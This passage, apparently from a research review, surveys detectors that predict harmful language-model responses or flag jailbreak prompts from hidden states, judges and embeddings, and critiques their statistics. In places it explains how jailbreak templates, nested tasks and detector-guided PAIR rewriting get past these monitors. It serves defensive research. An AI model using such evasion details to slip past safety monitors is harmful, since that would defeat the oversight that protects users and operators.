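where $O$ is a judge's score between 0 and 1 for the finished response $y$, and the expectation covers the ways the response could continue. The opening words of a dangerous answer can therefore have a high value before anything harmful appears.

Setting $t = 0$ gives a target for prediction before generation:

$$V(x) = \sum_y P(y \mid x)\,O(x, y).$$

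If the judge gives only 0 or 1, $V(x)$ is $r(x)$, the probability of a harmful response. With graded scores, $V(x)$ combines probability and severity. It is 0.09 if 10% of responses score 0.9 and the rest score 0, but also if every response scores 0.09, so it helps to report probability and severity separately.

### How many samples to take

The sum has far too many terms to calculate, so Kavumba and colleagues sample $M$ continuations and average their scores:

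$$\hat V = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} O(x, y^{(m)}).$$

They used 16 samples at temperature 0.7, four from each of two Llama 3 and two Qwen2.5 models. Mixing models suits a classifier meant to work with any model. If the goal is to predict one model's responses, all the samples should come from that model, generated with the system prompt and temperature it will use in deployment.

If the judge scores each response 0 or 1, the standard error of the estimate is $\sqrt{r(1-r)/M}$, where $r$ is the risk and $M$ is the number of samples. For a risk of 5% and 16 samples, the standard error is 5.4 percentage points, more than the risk itself, and the chance of seeing no harmful response is 44%. Reducing the standard error to 1 point takes 475 samples, and a formal bound on one prompt's risk can require just as many.

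Training a predictor requires fewer samples per prompt, because a single sampled label is an unbiased estimate of the prompt's risk and the noise partly cancels over thousands of prompts. The noise still limits test scores. Suppose half the prompts have a 90% risk and half have a 10% risk. A predictor that output each prompt's exact risk would have an AUROC of only 0.90 against one sampled label per prompt.

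When Kavumba and colleagues trained StreamGuard on the maximum of the 16 scores instead of the average, the share of harmful responses it caught by the end of the first unsafe sentence rose from 92.6% to 95.1%. But its false-positive rate on harmless responses also rose, from 4.5% to 6.8%. The maximum also tends to increase with the number of samples.

The number of samples needed also depends on the temperature. For Llama 3.1 8B, Larsen found that the label from one response matched the label from many samples 98.7% of the time at temperature 0 and 90.3% at temperature 1. Larsen recommends one sample at temperature 0, three at low temperatures and more at higher ones. This advice is for finding a prompt's usual label, which is easier than estimating a small risk. If 10% of a prompt's responses are harmful, three samples would all be harmless 73% of the time.

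Raising the temperature does not necessarily make responses more harmful. Across Larsen's four models, full compliance was lowest (3.0%) at temperature 1, possibly because the responses became less coherent.

### What the judge adds

More samples don't correct a biased judge. If the judge flags a share $s$ of harmful responses and a share $f$ of harmless ones, the measured risk tends toward

$$m = s\,r + f\,(1 - r).$$

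If the true risk $r$ is 2%, and a classifier flags 90% of harmful responses ($s = 0.9$) and 5% of harmless ones ($f = 0.05$), the measured risk $m$ is 6.7%, more than three times the true risk. The formula $r = (m - f)/(s - f)$ corrects for this, but it requires accurate estimates of $s$ and $f$.

*What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) applied eight common evaluators to the same 1,040 responses from Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B to prompts with nonsense suffixes. The attack success rate ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%, depending on the evaluator and model. One of the researchers labeled all the responses by hand and counted 4.2% of Llama 2's and 5.0% of Llama 3's as successful attacks. OpenAI's moderation classifier flagged 34 Llama 3 responses that the researcher did not count, and 32 of them appeared to be refusals, mostly of requests about bombs or weapons. Changing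 the cutoff on a rating scale also changed the success rate, from 4.6% when scores of 3 or more out of 5 counted to 1.3% when only 5s did.

Some of the disagreement is about what to measure. Wan and colleagues distinguish following the instruction from producing something that could cause harm. For example, a model asked to write fake news might produce an obviously absurd story, which follows the instruction but is unlikely to mislead anyone. Researchers should decide how to label such cases before they collect labels, because the predictor will learn to reproduce that decision.

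Judges are also less reliable on some material. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found that language models were poor at spotting unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance, but better at spotting explicit content such as violence. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared judges with 6,442 human-verified labels on responses to attacks. On average, the judges did only slightly better than chance, and they substantially overestimated the attacks' success. One reason is that attacks can produce distorted text unlike the harmful responses judges learned from. A correction based on ordinary responses may therefore fail on jailbreaks, so it is safer to check some responses to each type of attack by hand.

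### ForeSight

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *ForeSight*, trained a detector on response labels. They worked in five steps:

1. They had Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B respond to prompts from five safety benchmarks, and saved the hidden states from just after the first response token.
2. Three language models judged each complete response. The researchers kept only the responses on which all three agreed.
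3. In each layer, they trained a linear classifier with a penalty that pushes most weights to zero. They then kept the most heavily weighted numbers in the hidden state, up to 35% of the total weight.
4. They grouped the remaining numbers that behaved similarly across the training prompts and averaged each group, which left at most 20 averages per layer.
5. They gave more weight to layers whose classifiers had done well on validation prompts, then trained a small neural network on all the averages to output the probability of a harmful response.

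On a third model, Mistral 7B, the selection and grouping reduced 131,072 numbers to 640 and raised the average F1 from 80.0% to 88.3%.

ForeSight had the best published F1 in nine of ten combinations of model and benchmark. The most informative comparison is with Latent Guard, the harmfulness detector from *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, which Wang and colleagues retrained on the same response labels. However, ForeSight's F1 averages the scores for the harmful and harmless classes, while Latent Guard's appears to cover only the harmful class. On S-Eval with Qwen, for example, Latent Guard has a published F1 of 33.3% and an accuracy of 91.0%. At that accuracy, an average over both classes would be at least 47%. The table shows Latent Guard's scores converted to the two-class average using the published accuracies.

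| Benchmark | Llama, ForeSight | Llama, Latent Guard | Qwen, ForeSight | Qwen, Latent Guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmEval | 78.5% | 60.7% | 83.1% | 74.5% |
| S-Eval | 73.7% | 70.3% | 72.0% | 64.2% |
| CatQA | 63.7% | 42.4% | 74.5% | 69.3% |
| ToxicChat | 79.3% | 80.0% | 81.5% | 77.2% |
| WildJailbreak | 70.5% | 58.1% | 72.5% | 73.5% |
| Average | 73.1% | 62.3% | 76.7% | 71.7% |

ForeSight is still better on average, but its lead on Qwen shrinks from 28 points to 5. Some of the scores also depend on very few harmful responses. Qwen gave only nine unanimously harmful responses to HarmEval, and the test results are consistent with a test set containing only one of them. Both detectors caught it, but ForeSight raised one false alarm and Latent Guard raised two, which accounts for the whole difference between their scores of 83.1% and 74.5%.

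Keeping only unanimous labels probably makes the task easier. The filter removed 229 of the 456 Qwen responses that at least two of the three judges called harmful. In Wan and colleagues' comparison, the evaluators disagreed on 39 of the 48 responses that the human annotator counted as successful attacks, so requiring unanimity would have discarded most of them. On the cases that the filter removed, ForeSight's score still rose with the number of judges who voted "harmful", but the rank correlation averaged only 0.34.

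### Before and after the first token

ForeSight reads the hidden states after the model has chosen its first token, so it comes close to prediction before generation but has extra information. The values before and after that token are related by

$$V(x) = \sum_{y_1} p(y_1 \mid x)\,V(x, y_1).$$

Suppose a model's response to a prompt starts with "I" 70% of the time and "Sure" 30% of the time, and that 1% of the responses starting with "I" are harmful, compared with 80% of those starting with "Sure". Before the first token is sampled, the best possible estimate of the probability of a harmful response is 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.8, or about 25%. Afterward, it is either 1% or 80%. Because the token is sampled at random, no measurement of the prompt alone can determine which it will be.

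Wang and colleagues also applied their classifier to the state before the first token and found lower accuracy. They conclude that the first token adds information, which must be true to some extent when the model samples it. But they did not retrain the classifier for the earlier state, so the test does not show how much information that state contains. Park and colleagues' probe, which used the last prompt token, predicted jailbreak success well in one model.

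The input-only comparison is less convincing. Wang and colleagues gave text classifiers either the prompt alone or up to 25 tokens of the response. The classifiers did poorly with short openings and improved with more text, whereas ForeSight did well with only the first-token states. They take this as evidence that the risk in a prompt is a poor guide to the response. However, most of the text classifiers weren't trained on the two models' responses. A fairer baseline would be a classifier trained on the prompts' text with the same response labels, since it could learn which requests each model tends to answer.

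ForeSight's accuracy also drops on new kinds of prompts. When Wang and colleagues trained it on one benchmark and tested it on the other four, F1 averaged 52% for Llama and 63% for Qwen. Random guessing would score about 50% or slightly less, so little of what the Llama detector learned carried over. Its false alarms included sensitive prompts that received safe responses, which suggests it still partly measures how harmful the request is. It also missed some harmful responses to jailbreaks that used roleplay or hypothetical scenarios.

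There is only weak evidence that the model uses what ForeSight detects. Moving the first-token state away from the harmful side of the detector's direction lowered the share of harmful responses from 79.3% to 70.0%, but a random edit lowered it to 74.4%.

### Asking the model

Asking the model whether it will refuse is much simpler and also works with closed models. Gondil (2026) tested this in *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?* with 300 requests on ten sensitive topics, at five levels of harm, plus two paraphrases of each. The model first predicted whether it would refuse and gave its confidence from 1 to 5. It then received the same request in a new conversation.

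| Model | Correct predictions | Correct when confidence was 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 95.7% | 98.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 93.0% | 96.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 88.9% | 89.8% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 80.0% | 76.3% |

These accuracies are high partly because many of the requests were easy to predict. The models almost never refused requests at the third level, and they refused 57% at the fourth. If they also answered everything at the first two levels and refused everything at the fifth, a rule that predicted refusal only for the top two levels would be right about 93% of the time. That rule uses only the harmfulness of the request, so it needs no self-knowledge. On requests that a model sometimes refused and sometimes answered, the accuracy of the models' predictions fell to between 56% and 79%.

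Gondil also measures how well a model separates the two outcomes, apart from any general tendency to predict refusal:

$$d' = z(\text{hit rate}) - z(\text{false-alarm rate}).$$

A hit is a refusal that the model predicted, a false alarm is a predicted refusal that did not happen, and $z$ converts a rate into standard deviations of a normal distribution. For example, a hit rate of 95% and a false alarm rate of 10% give a $d'$ of 1.64 + 1.28 = 2.92. Llama's $d'$ was 3.29, higher than GPT-5.2's 2.40, even though Llama's accuracy was lower. Llama predicted refusal too often, and adjusting the threshold could correct much of that.

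Researchers disagree about whether a model uses information only it has when it predicts its own behavior. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes evidence that models trained to predict their own behavior do so better than other models trained to predict that same behavior. It also describes a rival explanation, that a model predicts any similar model well and is most similar to itself. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) found that, in the tests it examined, a linear probe on the input embeddings performed as well as the models themselves. A model may also make the prediction by simulating its response and then describing it.

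A prediction can be useful even without introspection, but Gondil's test does not show that asking the model would predict harmful responses. A response that is not a refusal can still be harmless, and the test included no jailbreaks, which might mislead the model when it predicts as well as when it responds. The question also adds text to the prompt, so the model makes its prediction from different hidden states than those that produce the response. For an open model, a probe on the original prompt avoids that problem and needs no extra generation. For a closed model, sampling several responses and judging them is slower than asking but measures the behavior directly.

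### Scoring a whole model

*N-GLARE* (Lin, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses hidden states to rank models by safety, without predicting individual responses. Developers normally get such a ranking from red-teaming, in which people or other models attack a model and judge its answers. N-GLARE instead runs the model over stored conversations and records its hidden states just before each assistant turn. The conversations fall into four sets: ordinary ones, jailbreaks, plain harmful requests, and jailbreaks in which a standard refusal replaces the assistant's responses.

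The method first finds the directions along which states from ordinary conversations vary most. For any state $h_t$, the residual $e_t$ is the part that these directions can't reproduce. The method then measures the angle between the residual and the model's movement to the next turn:

$$\theta_t = \arccos\frac{(h_{t+1} - h_t)\cdot e_t}{\lVert h_{t+1} - h_t\rVert\,\lVert e_t\rVert}.$$

An angle below 90 degrees means the conversation is moving the model further from its ordinary states. For example, a movement of (1, 1) and a residual of (0, 2) form an angle of 45 degrees.

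N-GLARE compares the angles from two sets of conversations at each stage using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and grows as they overlap less. The model's score is the average of two ratios. The first is the total divergence between jailbreaks and ordinary conversations divided by the total divergence between plain harmful requests and ordinary conversations. The second is the smallest divergence between jailbreaks and refusals at any stage divided by the largest. If the first ratio is 3/4 and the second is 0.2/0.5, the score is (0.75 + 0.4)/2 = 0.575.

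Lin and colleagues compared these scores with the average results of 21 red-teaming tests on more than 40 models. They report that the two rankings agreed strongly, especially within small groups of models, and slightly less as they added more models. Their results table suggests weaker agreement. Llama 3 8B had one of the best red-teaming results, 80.0%, but a latent score of only 0.16, lower than almost any other model's. Across 32 of the 36 models in the table, the rank correlation between the average of the two listed ratios and the red-teaming result is below 0.2. If the final score uses those ratios, N-GLARE is a poor way to compare models from different families.

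The rankings also depend partly on the stored conversations. Replacing one jailbreak dataset with another gave an average rank correlation of 0.72 between the old and new rankings. Lin and colleagues estimate that their method takes less than 1% of the computation red-teaming does, but they count processing a whole example as a single token and leave out the work of creating the jailbreaks.

N-GLARE may be more useful for following one model through training. When the researchers fine-tuned a model to prefer harmful responses, the latent measurements changed before the model's behavior did in about 76% of runs.

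## Using all layers, all tokens or a text embedding

A probe on one layer at the last prompt token uses 4,096 of the 5.2 million numbers that Llama 3.1 8B computes for a 40-token prompt. Attention can bring information from the whole prompt to that position. But the state there is mainly used to predict the next token, so some of what the model computed about a harmful request may be missing or in a form the probe can't detect. The layer matters too. *Defending against Jailbreak through Early Exit Generation of Large Language Models* (2024) compared successful jailbreaks with plain harmful requests and harmless prompts. At layer 6 the jailbreaks lay near the harmful requests, but in deeper layers they moved toward the harmless prompts.

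Several newer detectors use more layers or more tokens, and others use no hidden states. Most of them learn from request labels, not response labels.

### What a last-token probe misses

*Before the Last Token* (Doda, 2026) tested probes in the style of SafeSwitch, a 2025 monitoring system. SafeSwitch uses a probe on the last prompt token to decide whether to turn on a second component, which makes the model refuse. If the probe misses a prompt, the second component never runs.

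Doda took the published SafeSwitch probe for Llama 3.1 8B and trained similar ones for two other models, using only plain harmful and harmless prompts. Doda tested the probes on harmful requests from the SorryBench benchmark, the same requests inside jailbreak templates, and XSTest, a set of harmless prompts written to resemble unsafe ones.

| Share of prompts flagged | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | OLMo 3 7B |
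|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful requests | 95.0% | 94.6% | 95.0% |
| The same requests in jailbreak templates | 72.2% | 86.9% | 63.6% |
| Harmless XSTest prompts | 23.0% | 32.5% | 36.0% |

Lowering the threshold would catch more jailbreaks but also flag more harmless prompts. A larger probe didn't reliably help either. These probes first compress the hidden state to 64 numbers, and raising that to 1,024 increased jailbreak detection from 72.2% to 78.0% for Llama but lowered it from 63.6% to 55.7% for OLMo.

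The compression also limits which differences a probe can detect. Doda computed the direction from harmless training prompts to the missed jailbreaks, then measured how much of its squared length lies within the 64 dimensions the probe uses. For Llama, the share was 3.5%, compared with an average of 64 / 4,096, or 1.6%, for a random direction. The probe can therefore detect little of what distinguishes the missed jailbreaks from harmless prompts, which is unsurprising because its training data contained no jailbreaks.

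Doda then applied the same probes at earlier tokens. Doda could locate the original request inside the template in 35% to 55% of the missed jailbreaks, depending on the model. In these cases, the probe's highest score over the request's tokens was always above the threshold. For Llama, this score averaged 0.998, compared with 0.174 at the last token. Doda concludes that the harm is detectable at the request but no longer at the end of the prompt. Chowdhury and colleagues found something similar for roleplay.

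However, taking the maximum score over all tokens flagged every jailbreak and every XSTest prompt. For Llama, the average maximum on XSTest was also 0.998. A high score somewhere in a prompt is therefore no evidence of harm, so the result for the located requests is much weaker than it looks. The probes were trained only on last tokens, so their scores on ordinary words may mean very little. A fair test would put harmless requests in the same templates and take the maximum over those requests' tokens.

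### Modeling the whole token sequence

A sequence model avoids the problem with the maximum because it uses the pattern across all the tokens. Doda first reduced the state at each token to 64 numbers with principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps the directions along which states vary most. The next step was to fit two hidden Markov models, one to plain harmful prompts and one to harmless ones. A hidden Markov model describes a sequence as switching between a few unobserved conditions (two in this case), each with its own typical range of values. The score for a prompt with $T$ tokens is

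$$s = \frac{1}{T}\big[\log p_{\text{harmful}}(z_1,\ldots,z_T) - \log p_{\text{harmless}}(z_1,\ldots,z_T)\big],$$

where $z_t$ is the reduced state at token $t$. For example, if a 50-token prompt has a log likelihood of −3,000 under the harmful model and −3,100 under the harmless one, its score is 2. Doda set the threshold using the plain training prompts alone.

| Model | Jailbreaks flagged | Earlier misses recovered | Harmless XSTest prompts flagged |
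|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 98.1% | 236 of 250 | 9.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 97.0% | 106 of 118 | 15.0% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 97.0% | 310 of 328 | 6.0% |

The sequence model catches more jailbreaks than the last-token probe and raises fewer false alarms, so the improvement can't come from a lower threshold. But the model may be detecting jailbreak templates rather than harm, because none of the test sets contained harmless requests in those templates. Prompt length could also affect the results, since jailbreaks and XSTest prompts differ in length. Doda found only a weak to moderate correlation between length and score within each test set (up to 0.48), but this doesn't rule out an effect between sets. Doda presents the method as a diagnostic tool, not a finished detector.

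### HERALD's trajectory through the layers

HERALD, a detector that Mohammad and Bayazıt (2026) introduced in *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics*, stays at the last prompt token but uses every layer. For each layer $\ell$, it computes a harmfulness direction $v_\ell$ by LDA from WildGuardMix, a dataset of harmful and harmless prompts that includes jailbreaks. It then takes the cosine similarity between that direction and the hidden state:

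$$p_\ell = \frac{h_\ell \cdot v_\ell}{\lVert h_\ell\rVert\,\lVert v_\ell\rVert}.$$

The values from the first layer to the last form a trajectory, which HERALD summarizes in seven features. The table shows them for an invented five-layer model with the trajectory 0, 0.1, 0.3, 0.4, 0.4.

| Feature | Value |
|---|---|
| Final value | 0.4 |
| Mean | 0.24 |
| Rise from first layer to last | 0.4 |
| Curvature (average size of $p_{\ell+1} - 2p_\ell + p_{\ell-1}$) | 0.1 |
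| Share of steps that go up | 3/4 |
| Onset layer (first value above a threshold, here 0.25) | 3 |
| Value at the onset layer | 0.3 |

A neural network with about 290 parameters turns the features into a probability that the prompt is harmful. The directions for a 32-layer model take up 262 KB, and scoring a prompt adds one dot product per layer.

In Mohammad and Bayazıt's results on the jailbreak benchmark WildJailbreak, HERALD beats all four guard models they tested (separate safety classifiers such as Llama Guard) only when OLMo 2 supplies the hidden states. They write that it does so whichever model supplies them. The averages below are recalculated from the published scores on all eight benchmarks.

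| Detector | F1 on WildJailbreak | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|
| HERALD with Llama 3.1 8B | 95.8% | 86.3% |
| HERALD with Mistral 7B | 94.3% | 86.3% |
| HERALD with OLMo 2 7B | 98.4% | 89.4% |
| HERALD with Qwen3 8B | 92.1% | 84.7% |
| ShieldGemma 2 | 96.9% | 84.4% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 96.4% | 90.3% |

Llama Guard 3's eight scores average 90.3%, so unless one of those scores is a misprint, it is better overall than every version of HERALD. Its published average is 87.8%, which would put HERALD with OLMo 2 ahead.

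WildJailbreak also shares a source with HERALD's training data. On 412 prompts chosen to be unlike that data, HERALD with OLMo 2 scored 95.7%, less than a percentage point above Llama Guard 3. With Llama, it scored 93.1%, below both guard models in the table.

Most of HERALD's accuracy comes from the last layer. With OLMo 2, using only the final value of the trajectory gave an average F1 of 87.8%. Adding the other six features raised F1 by 1.5 points on average and by 2.1 points on WildJailbreak.

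HERALD still reached 80.6% with Llama when applied to the first token of the prompt instead of the last, which is hard to believe. The state at the first token contains no information about the rest of the prompt, and if that token is the chat template's start marker, the state is identical for every prompt. Until someone explains this figure, the smaller differences in the paper deserve little weight.

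### Why some harm trajectories rise and others fall

Mohammad and Bayazıt report that the trajectories of harmful prompts rise steadily through the layers, while those of harmless prompts stay flat or fluctuate. In Llama, on average, jailbreaks crossed the onset threshold at layer 7.4 and direct harmful requests crossed it at layer 14.2. *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace* (2026) also found that jailbreaks and harmless prompts are easy to separate in early layers.

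Other evidence points the opposite way. In HARC, semantic rewriting lowered the harmfulness score in nearly every layer, and *Defending against Jailbreak through Early Exit Generation* found that jailbreaks moved closer to harmless prompts in deeper layers. Hoffend (2025) measured the distance between each prompt's state and that of a comparison prompt in Llama 3.1 70B, using 240 plain harmful prompts and 60 jailbreaks. For plain harmful prompts, the distance grew until layers 75 to 77 of 80 and then fell by 6% to 13%. For jailbreaks, it peaked at layer 66 and then fell by 51%.

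Hoffend's result is the weakest of the three. In the published jailbreak example, the comparison prompt makes the same harmful request without the jailbreak text, so the distance measures the effect of the added text more than recognition of harm. Hoffend also notes the lack of harmless prompts with jailbreak formatting.

Differences in training data could explain much of the remaining disagreement. HARC's directions came from plain harmful requests and harmless prompts, whereas HERALD's training set included jailbreaks labelled "harmful". Suppose the average state is (0, 0) for harmless prompts, (4, 0) for plain harmful requests and (1, 4) for jailbreaks. The difference of means between plain harmful requests and harmless prompts gives the direction (1, 0), on which plain requests score 4 and jailbreaks score 1. If half of the harmful training prompts are jailbreaks, the direction becomes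 (0.78, 0.62), on which plain requests score 3.1 and jailbreaks score 3.3. The jailbreaks now look more harmful than the plain requests, even though the model's states are the same.

WildGuardMix also contains harmless prompts written like jailbreaks, which should cancel part of this effect if the second number reflects only style.

HERALD also computes a new direction at each layer, so a rising trajectory may only mean that harmful and harmless prompts become easier to tell apart in later layers, not that one signal is getting stronger.

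Token position is another possible cause. HARC measures harmfulness at the last token of the instruction. HERALD uses the last token of the prompt, where Zhao and colleagues found that states group by whether the model is about to refuse. HARC's plot also includes only successful jailbreaks, while HERALD's labels don't depend on whether a jailbreak works. If the models refused many of the jailbreaks, part of the rise HERALD measures could reflect the coming refusal.

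One of Mohammad and Bayazıt's experiments supports this. They took jailbreaks that the models normally refuse and ablated HERALD's direction at the layer where the trajectory rose fastest. Llama's refusal rate fell from 94.5% to 61.0%. Plotting the trajectories separately for refused and answered jailbreaks would be a simple check.

### The trend in the model's uncertainty

Nikolenko, Papucci and colleagues (2026), in *What Intermediate Layers Know*, tried to detect harmful prompts without training a classifier. They used the logit lens, which applies the model's output matrix to a hidden state in an earlier layer, as if the remaining layers did not exist. This gives a rough next-token prediction at every position in the prompt. The entropy of each prediction measures how uncertain it is:

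$$H_t = -\sum_v p_t(v)\,\log p_t(v),$$

where $p_t(v)$ is the probability of token $v$ at position $t$. Two equally likely tokens give an entropy of 0.69, and probabilities of 90% and 10% give 0.33.

The most accurate score on Llama and Qwen was the fraction of token-to-token steps where entropy moved in the direction typical of harmful prompts. This direction had to be set for each model, because entropy tended to fall on harmful prompts in Llama and Qwen but rise in Gemma. If the direction is down and the entropies are 5, 4, 4.5, 3 and 2, the score is 3/4. About two thirds of the way through the layers, the score had an average AUROC of 0.941 for both Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, and 0.759 for Gemma 7B.

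The method failed against harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. With the harmless half of JailbreakBench as the comparison set, average AUROC dropped to 0.348, 0.347 and 0.436. These values are worse than guessing, which means the harmless prompts usually received higher harm scores than the harmful ones. Nikolenko and colleagues conclude that the signal reflects how a prompt is put together, not whether its meaning is harmful. Prompt length may contribute to the signal, but they leave a comparison with simple length and topic baselines to future work.

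Although they describe the method as jailbreak detection, their harmful prompts came from collections of plain harmful requests, and they did not check how the models responded.

### Combining features from several layers

Jiao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Safety From Within*, built a detector called SIREN that uses every layer and every token. At each layer, SIREN averages the hidden states over all tokens, then uses a linear probe to select the most useful numbers, much as ForeSight does. It multiplies the selected numbers by a weight for the layer,

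$$\alpha_\ell = \frac{f_\ell - f_{\min}}{f_{\max} - f_{\min}},$$

where $f_\ell$ is the probe's F1 on validation data. Layers with F1 scores of 71%, 75% and 79% would get weights of 0, 0.5 and 1. A small neural network then classifies the combined numbers.

On seven benchmarks of harmful prompts and responses, SIREN's average F1 was 3.3 to 15.0 points higher than guard models based on the same families of language model. The comparison favors SIREN, because it was trained on the training portions of those benchmarks, while Jiao and colleagues used the guard models as released. Even so, Qwen3Guard did better on two of them, ToxicChat and WildGuard. In a fairer test, on a benchmark of reasoning text that SIREN had not trained on, SIREN led by an average of 11.2 points at the 8B size.

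In Qwen3 4B, single-layer probes did best in the middle of the model, at about 79%, and SIREN scored about 8 points higher. Some of that gain could come from using a neural network instead of a linear probe, rather than from combining layers. Averaging over tokens can also dilute the harmful part of a jailbreak prompt. If the harmful request takes up 20 of the prompt's 400 tokens, those tokens contribute only 5% of the average, although later tokens may carry some of the same information.

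Jiao and colleagues estimate that a guard model needs about four times as much computation as SIREN because it writes out its verdict. However, they assume that the guard writes four tokens and reuses its earlier calculations, so writing the verdict should add only about 4% to the computation needed to process a 100-token prompt. Most of the difference must have another cause, such as longer instructions for the guard. SIREN does save computation if it runs on the deployed model, whose hidden states are available anyway.

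### Distances to stored examples

*SALLIE* (Azov, Rivlin and Shtar, 2026) compares a new prompt with about 65,000 stored examples instead of computing a direction. It works with vision-language models and covers both jailbreaks and prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in a document or image to override the model's original instructions. At each layer, it finds the stored examples whose last-token states are most similar to the new prompt's and calculates the share that are malicious. It then averages these shares over a range of layers. For example, if 4, 3 and 2 of the five most similar examples are malicious at three layers, the score is (0.8 + 0.6 + 0.4) / 3 = 0.6.

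SALLIE's F1 was 87% with Phi-3.5, 84% with Gemma 3 and 52% with SmolVLM2. Azov and colleagues chose thresholds that kept the false positive rate on validation data to 0.1%, but on the test data the rate rose to 6% for text with Gemma and 11% for images with Phi. With Phi, SALLIE caught every attack delivered through an image but missed 39% of text jailbreaks. With Gemma, it missed all 140 image injections from one source, despite its overall F1 of 84%.

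Averaging over tokens, as SIREN does, was unusable for text here, with false-positive rates above 80%. It may work better in SIREN because the probes can learn to ignore irrelevant differences, whereas a plain distance counts all of them. When Azov and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 mini to judge each input, it reached an F1 of 93%, higher than any version of SALLIE, but this requires an extra call to another model for every prompt.

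### Response states in diffusion language models

Most language models write one token at a time, so they have no hidden states for the response until they start writing it. A masked diffusion language model starts with blank response positions and fills them in over several steps, in any order. It computes a hidden state for every blank from the beginning, so a detector can also use these states before any of the response is written.

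Hazimeh, Abdelraheem and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Prompt*, trained one linear classifier on the average state of the prompt tokens and another on the average state of the blanks. Their detector, ReFuse, combines the two probabilities:

$$s(x) = \lambda\,p_{\text{prompt}}(x) + (1-\lambda)\,p_{\text{response}}(x).$$

If $\lambda$ is 0.5 and the classifiers give 0.2 and 0.9, the score is 0.55.

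Hazimeh and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if it got past the detector and the model then wrote a harmful response. The table shows attack success rates on LLaDA 8B, along with refusals of harmless XSTest prompts.

| Defense | Average of nine attacks | Attack with blanks inside the prompt | XSTest refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.3% | 97.1% | 12.2% |
| Prompt classifier | 11.3% | 63.4% | 12.2% |
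| Response classifier | 11.6% | 6.3% | 20.0% |
| ReFuse | 3.3% | 8.6% | 15.6% |

The two classifiers have similar averages but miss different attacks. The response classifier is far better at detecting attacks that mix blanks into the prompt, a method that works only on diffusion models, but much worse at detecting requests rewritten by PAIR.

ReFuse did less well on another diffusion model, Dream 7B. It lowered average attack success from 44.3% to 13.2%, but one attack that nests the request in a harmless-looking task still worked 87% of the time. A safety reminder added to the prompt did almost as well on average, at 13.9%. ReFuse also needs one extra pass over the prompt. When the attacking model in PAIR was given ReFuse's score, it succeeded on 11.1% of harmful goals after nine rounds of rewriting, compared with 0.6% in the ordinary PAIR test.

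### Detection without hidden states

People outside the company that runs a model usually have only the text of the prompt. *Improved Large Language Model Jailbreak Detection via Pretrained Embeddings* (2024) trained ordinary classifiers, such as a random forest of 100 decision trees, on text embeddings of prompts.

Qiu and Li (2026), in *Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures*, replaced the classifier with distances. They fine-tuned a text encoder so that prompts with the same label end up close together, then divided the harmful and harmless examples into clusters. With $d_h$ the cosine distance from a new prompt to the nearest harmful cluster center and $d_b$ the distance to the nearest harmless one, the probability of harm is

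$$p = \frac{e^{-d_h/T}}{e^{-d_h/T} + e^{-d_b/T}}.$$

The temperature $T$ sets how sharply the probability responds to the distances. If $d_h$ is 0.2, $d_b$ is 0.4 and $T$ is 0.1, the probability is 88%.

Fine-tuning the encoder raised accuracy by 9 to 18 percentage points on four benchmarks, so a standard embedding leaves out much of the relevant information. The encoder's AUROC was 0.17 to 0.31 higher than Llama Guard 3's, but Qiu and Li adapted their encoder to each benchmark and used Llama Guard as released. When the attacker spread the instructions over several turns, embedding all the user's messages so far worked better than embedding only the latest one.

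A prompt's embedding can capture a lot of useful information, as Lu and colleagues showed by using regression to predict the model's persona from embeddings of user messages. But the embedding is the same whichever chat model receives the prompt, so a detector can learn how a particular model behaves only from labels of that model's responses, which go out of date when the model changes. Researchers also can't add or ablate an embedding direction inside the chat model to test whether it affects refusals.

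First-token probabilities do depend on the chat model, and some providers make them available. In *LLM Jailbreak Detection for (Almost) Free!*, Chen, Xia and colleagues (2025) used the probability of the most likely first token as a measure of confidence. They expected jailbreaks to make the model less confident than harmless prompts do. This held for Llama 2 7B, with an AUROC of 0.89 on AutoDAN jailbreaks. For the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Vicuna, AUROC was 0.17 and 0.05, because jailbreaks made these models more confident.

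Chen and colleagues therefore added a short instruction before the prompt, such as a statement that the model is a good assistant, and raised the temperature. A higher temperature can change which of two prompts gets the more confident prediction. For instance, logits of 10, 9 and 1 give a top probability of 73%, and logits of 10, 8 and 8 give 79%. At temperature 2, the probabilities become 62% and 58%. With both changes, AUROC for the two Vicuna models rose to 0.80 and 0.94. It fell for one of the six models, Guanaco 13B, from 0.77 to 0.75.

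Confidence doesn't show which first token the model favors, so a model that gives "I" a probability of 84% because it is about to refuse gets the same score as one that gives "Sure" a probability of 84%. *Single-pass Detection of Jailbreaking Input in Large Language Models* (2025) uses the probabilities of the first few tokens, which retains more information. The models in Chen and colleagues' main tests are also several years old and don't write out their reasoning before answering.

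The table compares the methods by what they require and where they have failed.

| Method | Access needed | Added cost | Known failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last-token probe (SafeSwitch) | Hidden state at the last prompt token | Almost none | Missed 13% to 36% of harmful requests in jailbreak templates |
| Token sequence model | Hidden states at all prompt tokens | A small calculation per token | Flagged 6% to 15% of harmless XSTest prompts |
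| HERALD | Last-token states at all layers | One dot product per layer | F1 fell from 86.3% to 81.5% when 200 harmless tokens followed the prompt |
| Entropy trend | Hidden states at all prompt tokens, plus the output matrix | One vocabulary-sized calculation per token and layer used | Worse than guessing against harmless look-alikes |
| SIREN | Hidden states at all layers and tokens | Little on the deployed model, otherwise one pass through a second model | Less accurate than Qwen3Guard on two of seven benchmarks |
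| SALLIE | Last-token states and a store of labeled examples | 0.2 to 0.7 seconds for 1,000 tokens of text, including the model's own pass | Missed all 140 image injections from one source with Gemma 3 |
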